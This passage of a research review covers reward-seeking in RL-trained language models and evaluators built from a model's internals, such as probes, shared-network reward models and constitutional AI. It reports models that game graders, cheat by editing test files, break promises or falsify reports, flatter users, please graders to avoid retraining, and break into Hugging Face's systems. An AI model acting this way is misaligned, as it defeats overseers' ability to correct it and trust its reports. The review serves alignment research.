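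The researchers checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified the grader and leadership models on all four coding tests. It identified the user model on only one test and found a slight lean towards the grader on the other three. The researchers think they had not trained this model well enough. The result still suggests that changes between versions of a model are more informative than the exact score of any one version.

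They then applied the method to four versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, taken from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each version to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so a general increase in responsiveness to the documents does not explain the shift. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

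In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. One copy had learned that the grader wanted the task finished no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which the researchers use for coding style because differences between percentages shrink near 0 and 100.

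| Version of o3 | Grader wants the task finished | Grader wants honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before seeing any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when the grader wanted the task finished. Learning that the leadership wanted honesty therefore made almost no difference, but the model kept its promise nearly every time once it learned that the grader did. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

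Training that taught models to cheat had the same effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programming tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preferred way of building lists, and the version that cheated shifted 86 points. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 shifted 2 points before the training and 15 after. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to do that.

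All the evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to get their own documents right, had warned that a negative result on a new model could also come from documents that did not work well.

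### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a theory of why such traits spread. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a method that splits the change in how often a model shows a trait into separate training pressures and measures each one. The theory predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

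An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how variety could have this effect. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward (reward-seeking) or does not (direct skill). Training makes the higher-scoring kind more common, and the model also gets better at the kind it uses more. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and direct skill improves slowly, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves faster. Otherwise direct skill catches up, and training no longer favours reward-seeking.

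A stripped-down version makes the role of variety clearer. Let p be the share of attempts that include reward-seeking, and let G be its advantage in score. Under policy-gradient training with a step size of k, each round raises a small p by about

k × G × p²

The growth is slow when p is small, partly because training can strengthen only what the model tries. A rise of kGp² in p lowers 1/p by about kG, so the effect is easy to add up. Suppose one environment lowers 1/p by 50 in total before direct skill catches up. Suppose also that a habit of reward-seeking carries over fully between environments and direct skills don't carry over at all.

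| Number of environments | Reward-seeking starts at 1 in 1,000 | Reward-seeking starts at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,950 |
| 10 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 15 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 9,250 |
| 25 | nearly all attempts | 1 in 8,750 |
| 250 | nearly all attempts | nearly all attempts |

A habit that starts out ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. The simulations in *Physics of RL* showed a similar trade-off, which was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The result holds only if reward-seeking helps on average at first and carries over between environments at least as well as direct skills do. It also relies on assumptions that the post calls unrealistic, such as that every attempt falls into one of two kinds.

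One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The same is true of a good understanding of what users want. Training in varied environments should favour general strategies over local tricks, but it favours reward-seeking over an honest effort to help only if reward-seeking scores better or carries over more easily. Graders that make mistakes would give reward-seeking such an advantage.

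### Motives that earn the same score

The experiments suggest that some trained systems pursue reward and others don't. The CoinRun agent gave up reward to keep running right, so it fits the last row of the table about smiles. The late version of o3 is closer to the third row. It also fits Byrnes's expectation, because it attended more closely to what the grader rewarded as the grader corrected it for longer. Turner's claim that reward need not become the goal still holds, but the guess that it probably would not looks weaker for language models with long reinforcement training.

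Models' internal representations also provide some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 represented easily cheated environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation was therefore contributing to the model's scores, rather than being knowledge it had but didn't use.

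But a model can follow a grader's preferences without valuing reward. The o3 tests did not give the model a chance to take the reward without doing any task, which Turner's definition requires. A habit of satisfying any checker would produce the same results. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that fit training equally well, with no particular reason to expect it over the others. A model might also please its grader only to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish such a model from one that wants approval for its own sake.

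A comment on *Physics of RL* considers a hypothetical health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise without end, or give good advice. Testing whether it reasons about its grader does not reliably distinguish these outcomes. An assistant that never thinks about its grader could still force people to exercise, and one that thinks about little else could give good advice for as long as someone is checking.

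The evidence is weakest for the two answers people discuss most. None of these experiments isolates a desire for the literal signal, the equivalent of wiring faces into smiles. GPT-4o's flattery could have come from a desire for thumbs-up ratings or from a habit of agreeing with people. The experiments also don't show a model still pursuing what the reward stood for after the reward stopped favouring it. The inoculation experiment comes closest, because the meaning of an act mattered more than the act itself, but the concept involved was misconduct.

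Meinke thinks reward-seeking is now common and uses it to explain a recent incident in which AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Their training had surely never rewarded that act, but in Meinke's view they were seeking a high score in a situation it had not covered.

More training on good behaviour may not do much to correct a reward-seeker. If developers penalise it for misbehaving, it may learn only that this kind of misbehaviour lowers its score. Adding examples where the coin had moved fixed the CoinRun agent because running right and getting the coin then earned different scores. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets the same score as one that shares its developers' aims, so training on those scores can't distinguish them.

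## Evaluators that borrow the learner's own understanding, 2022 to 2026

Developers can read every number inside a model as well as its answers. After pretraining, those numbers represent concepts, such as truth, that nobody could write down as a formula. Some researchers have therefore built evaluators that use the learner's own concepts, so people have to find a concept in the model instead of defining it.

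### Attaching value to a concept

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes proposed a direct version for a future machine that learns as he thinks the brain does. Suppose a teenager hears the person he most admires call the moon wonderful, and comes to love the moon. Moon posters and the idea of becoming an astronaut now appeal to him too. In Byrnes's simple model, the appeal of a thought is a weighted average of the values of the ideas in it. If "moon" is worth 10, "poster" is worth 0 and each makes up half the thought, a moon poster is worth 5.

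To do the same for human flourishing, developers would have the machine watch videos while people marked the moments that showed flourishing or in which someone mentioned it. The machine's internal activity at those moments should reveal its own concept of flourishing. Developers would then give that concept a very high value and set all other values to zero. They could instead train a detector on the marks and reward the machine whenever its thoughts activated the detector.

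The chosen neurons could just as well represent "someone saying the words in a video" as flourishing itself, so Byrnes wanted developers to study when those neurons were active and what they connected to. A machine that valued only flourishing might neglect to recharge its battery. Byrnes proposed letting useful steps like recharging regain value through ordinary learning, but they could then compete with flourishing. He did not know whether the plan would turn out well.

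Byrnes argued that someone who loves the moon would not trick himself into believing that a paper disc on his ceiling is the moon, because he would judge that plan by his present values. One reader replied that the same reasoning preserves mistakes. Someone who already thinks the disc is the moon will see a correction as a loss, since a distant rock is much harder to protect.

### Rewards from a model's internal activity

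Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire AI tested a reward of this kind in *Features as Rewards*. They wanted Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make fewer false claims in long answers. Checking each claim with a stronger model and a web search would have been slow and expensive.

They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, check claims in Gemma's answers. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from the internal activity of an unchanged copy of Gemma. Two probes found claims and estimated whether they were false. When these probes flagged a claim, the policy had to keep, retract or correct it. Another probe graded retractions and a fourth graded corrections. The reward was a product:

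reward = legibility × relevance × probe's estimate

The original Gemma judged legibility and relevance by reading the text. If the probe gave a clear, relevant correction a 20 per cent chance of being good, the correction would score 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original Gemma. That figure depends on the probes still flagging claims after training and on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

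| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained policy made fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Seeing corrections placed in its answer made the policy more accurate in the rest | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions dealt with false claims directly | 13 |

Much of the benefit came from the correction system, since the untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and with corrections placed in its answers, achieved a reduction of roughly 31 per cent. The trained policy made almost as many claims per answer on its own as before training (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not just become more cautious. The probes caught 56 per cent of the trained policy's false claims, and the policy failed to deal properly with 42 per cent of those caught.

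The best evidence that Gemma's activity contained useful knowledge came from a test that didn't train the policy. Gemma wrote 256 responses to each false claim, and choosing among them with the probes gave results nearly 15 percentage points better than choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The comparison slightly favours the probes because, unlike Gemma's ratings, they had learned from Gemini's verdicts. Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 with Gemini and web search.

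This evaluator is still crude. Each probe measures one narrow property, so the researchers needed separate scores for everything else they cared about. If the original Gemma represents a false claim as plausible, the policy may earn a high reward for making it. Gemini also graded the final results, so the probes could have learned a consistent mistake from its labels, and its grading could then have counted that mistake as a success. The researchers checked samples by hand for such errors.

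Training against an internal classifier can make that classifier less reliable. Prasad and colleagues tried to limit this by running the reward probes on the frozen copy of Gemma. After training, the probes worked about as well on the policy's own activity, but the researchers caution that more training could change this. Because the copy is frozen, the reward would still depend on what the original Gemma understood, even if the policy came to understand a subject better.

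### Building the judge from the learner

Many reward models borrow from the learner in a simpler way, by starting as a copy of the same network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes the change. Developers remove the final layer, which turns internal activity into predictions of the next word, and attach one that produces a single score:

r = w · h

Here h is a list of numbers representing the network's activity after it reads an answer, and w is a list of weights. Training on human comparisons sets w and usually adjusts the rest of the network too.

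In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started its reward models from saved versions of the chat model so that they would have the chat model's knowledge. OpenAI's much smaller reward model for InstructGPT was not guaranteed to have the knowledge of the model it evaluated.

An evaluator that shares the learner's knowledge can still score answers badly. Suppose h contains one number for accuracy and one for agreement with the user. A frank answer has values of 1 and 0, and a flattering answer has 0.4 and 1. If the raters' choices have produced weights of 1 and 0.7, the frank answer scores 1.0 and the flattering one scores 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. The network represents the flattering answer as less accurate but still scores it higher. Hibbard's critics made the same distinction between recognising a false smile and being rewarded for a real one.

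An evaluator built from a copy of a pretrained network also inherits that network's biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured systematically different values when they scored every word in their vocabularies as a possible reply to a question. The researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the original pretrained models gave to words. A score calculated from those probabilities alone showed the same pattern. Training on human comparisons had evidently not removed the bias. If the policy comes from the same network, it may share the bias, in which case neither model is likely to expose it.

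The two networks begin with the same concepts but diverge, because training changes the policy while the reward model usually stays fixed. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates them in turn, so that the reward model can still distinguish good answers from bad ones as the policy's answers change. However, the reward model's training signal comes from the policy's own updates, so a mistake that the policy has learned could spread to the reward model. *Cooper* (2025) updates both models within each training step and gives the reward model a reference answer alongside the policy's answer. The reference provides a check from outside the two models, but it is available only for questions that someone can already answer.

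### Judging by written principles

An evaluator can also borrow the learner's understanding through language. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, in which a model judges answers against a short list of written principles. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests, then trained on the improved versions. Next, it chose from pairs of answers the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in training a reward model, while people still judged helpfulness.

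The model's choice was a probability. If it gave the letter A a probability of 0.6 as its next word and B 0.2, the training target for A was 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. When the model reasoned before choosing, it tended to be overconfident, so the researchers limited the target to between 40 and 60 per cent.

The principles did not have to define harm, because the model had learned what people mean by the word. But the final reward was again a single score from a fixed reward model, and some policies trained against it for too long became too harsh or added the same stock reassurances to most of their replies to harmful requests.

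In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it also uses to train them. The earlier version listed separate principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Reasons may help a model deal with situations that no rule mentions, but they also make the result depend more on what the model understands by words such as "honest" or "harm". If the model acting as judge misreads the text, it could reward the same misreading in the model being trained.

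A model's interpretation of a constitution may change during training even though the text stays the same. A frozen judge keeps applying its old interpretation, while a judge that learns along with the policy may gradually interpret the text differently. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) lets the criteria themselves change by training one model both to solve problems and to write the criteria for judging its reasoning, with a separate reward for each role. The criteria can improve as the model does, but their quality depends on the reward for writing them.

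### What the brain has that reward-model training lacks

In Byrnes's model of the brain, a simple evaluator can also use learned concepts, because short-term predictors connect those concepts to inborn reactions. Standard training with a reward model has only some of the features that he thinks make this work.

| Feature of the brain, as Byrnes describes it | Standard reward-model training |
|---|---|
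| Inborn signals keep correcting learned values throughout life | Partly present: scores correct the policy during training, but usually not after release |
| Many separate signals train separate circuits | Mostly absent: developers may combine several signals, but the policy usually gets one total |
| Rewards can depend on what the learner is thinking | Absent: the reward model reads only text |
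| Inborn circuits control when a predictor learns | Mostly absent: developers choose the data and learning rate, but do not adjust learning to what the policy is attending to |

Probes such as those of Prasad and colleagues provide the third feature. *Brain-inspired LLM alignment* proposes moving closer to the second feature by using several reward scores and a human-written formula to combine them. It also argues that language models have less need for the rest of the brain's arrangement, because existing AI systems can judge complicated situations that a brainstem could never understand.

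Separate signals can also restrain one another. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes thinks a powerful machine rewarded only for other people's pleasure might strap everyone down and drug them. He thinks the desire for approval counteracts this in people by making them proud of being honest and respecting others' wishes. He would like to give a machine both drives but leave out spite, and does not yet know how strong each drive should be.

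Byrnes sees risks both in continuing to correct the machine and in stopping early. One risk of stopping is that the machine's concepts will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean what they did. His 2023 plan was to stop after one edit, which he called "a very non-human plan in that respect". In 2026 he leaned towards continuing to correct it, as the brain does.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which Byrnes published in February 2026, also points out that the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. He considers this separation essential for rewards based on internal states. When bad news about a friend hurts, the hurt changes what a person wants but does not directly change their belief in the news. In a language model, the same parameters hold both beliefs and desires, and reward can change them all. Byrnes therefore thinks simply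 adding internal detectors to the training of language models is almost certainly a very bad idea.

The frozen copy in the Gemma experiment provides some of this separation, because training cannot change how the copy represents a given text. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested updating only the parameters responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such parameters may not exist.

### Is human development encouraging?

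Pope thinks human childhood tells us more about AI training than evolution does. Some researchers note that evolution never made people pursue the spread of their genes as such, and take this as a warning that a trained system will not pursue what its designers wanted. Pope replies that no early human had a concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not attach value to it. Evolution also acted on genes, whereas reward in childhood acts on a brain that is already learning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years.

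Pope finds the results of human learning fairly reassuring, because people's values resemble what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out if given great power, and most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed a relative. Pope thinks childhood is a better guide to AI than evolution, which he calls a "stupidly low bar", but he does not claim it is a close guide. He later gave more weight to results from machine learning.

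Later in 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose argued that AI should be easier to shape than a child. They wrote that in the case of AI, "we are the innate reward system", and developers can inspect and adjust every connection. Parents, by contrast, can influence a child's brain only from outside, and most children still become reasonably kind.

Byrnes disputes the comparison in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He attributes adults' kindness mostly to inborn drives rather than parenting. He guesses that describing the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of simplified code, and nobody knows what that code is. A reward model does not copy these drives, because it learns the preferences of adults. For instance, an inborn trigger for laughter might depend on hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, which is very different from an adult's sense of humour.

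Byrnes also thinks the learners are too different. A pretrained language model imitates text because it outputs what it predicts will come next, whereas a child has to want to imitate someone and must turn what she sees and hears into movements of her own body. Brains also keep learning while they think about a problem, but language models normally do not change their parameters as they work. These differences do not show that language models are dangerous, and Byrnes says he finds both optimistic and pessimistic accounts of them plausible. He mainly worries that people building other kinds of AI will be reassured by an argument that does not apply to their systems.

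Pope's evidence shows that values can outlast the rewards that produced them. It is weaker evidence about other evaluators, because the billions of humans it draws on all have broadly similar inborn drives. OpenAI's o3 followed its grader more closely as training went on, which suggests that a different evaluator and learner can produce a different result. Byrnes's research depends on part of Pope's case, since Byrnes studies human social drives to find a way to build a kind machine. But he expects to have to work out how those drives operate first, and he doubts that ordinary reward-model training already reproduces them.
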